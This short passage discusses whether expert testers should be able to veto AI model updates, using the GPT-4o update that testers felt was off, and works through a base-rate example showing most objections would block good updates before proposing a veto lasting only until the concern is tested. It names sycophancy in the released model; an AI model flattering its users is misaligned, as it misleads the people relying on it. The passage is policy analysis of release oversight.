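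The GPT-4o update is the clearest case for an expert veto, since some testers noticed that the model felt off while the A/B test looked good. OpenAI later pledged to block launches on such impressions, but under its framework the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. A veto would also stop some good updates. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 3 of those and to 10 of the 95 good ones. About three quarters of their objections would then block good updates. A veto would do much less harm if it lasted only until the developer had tested the specific concern. For GPT-4o, a sycophancy test would probably have taken less time than the rollback and the repairs that followed.
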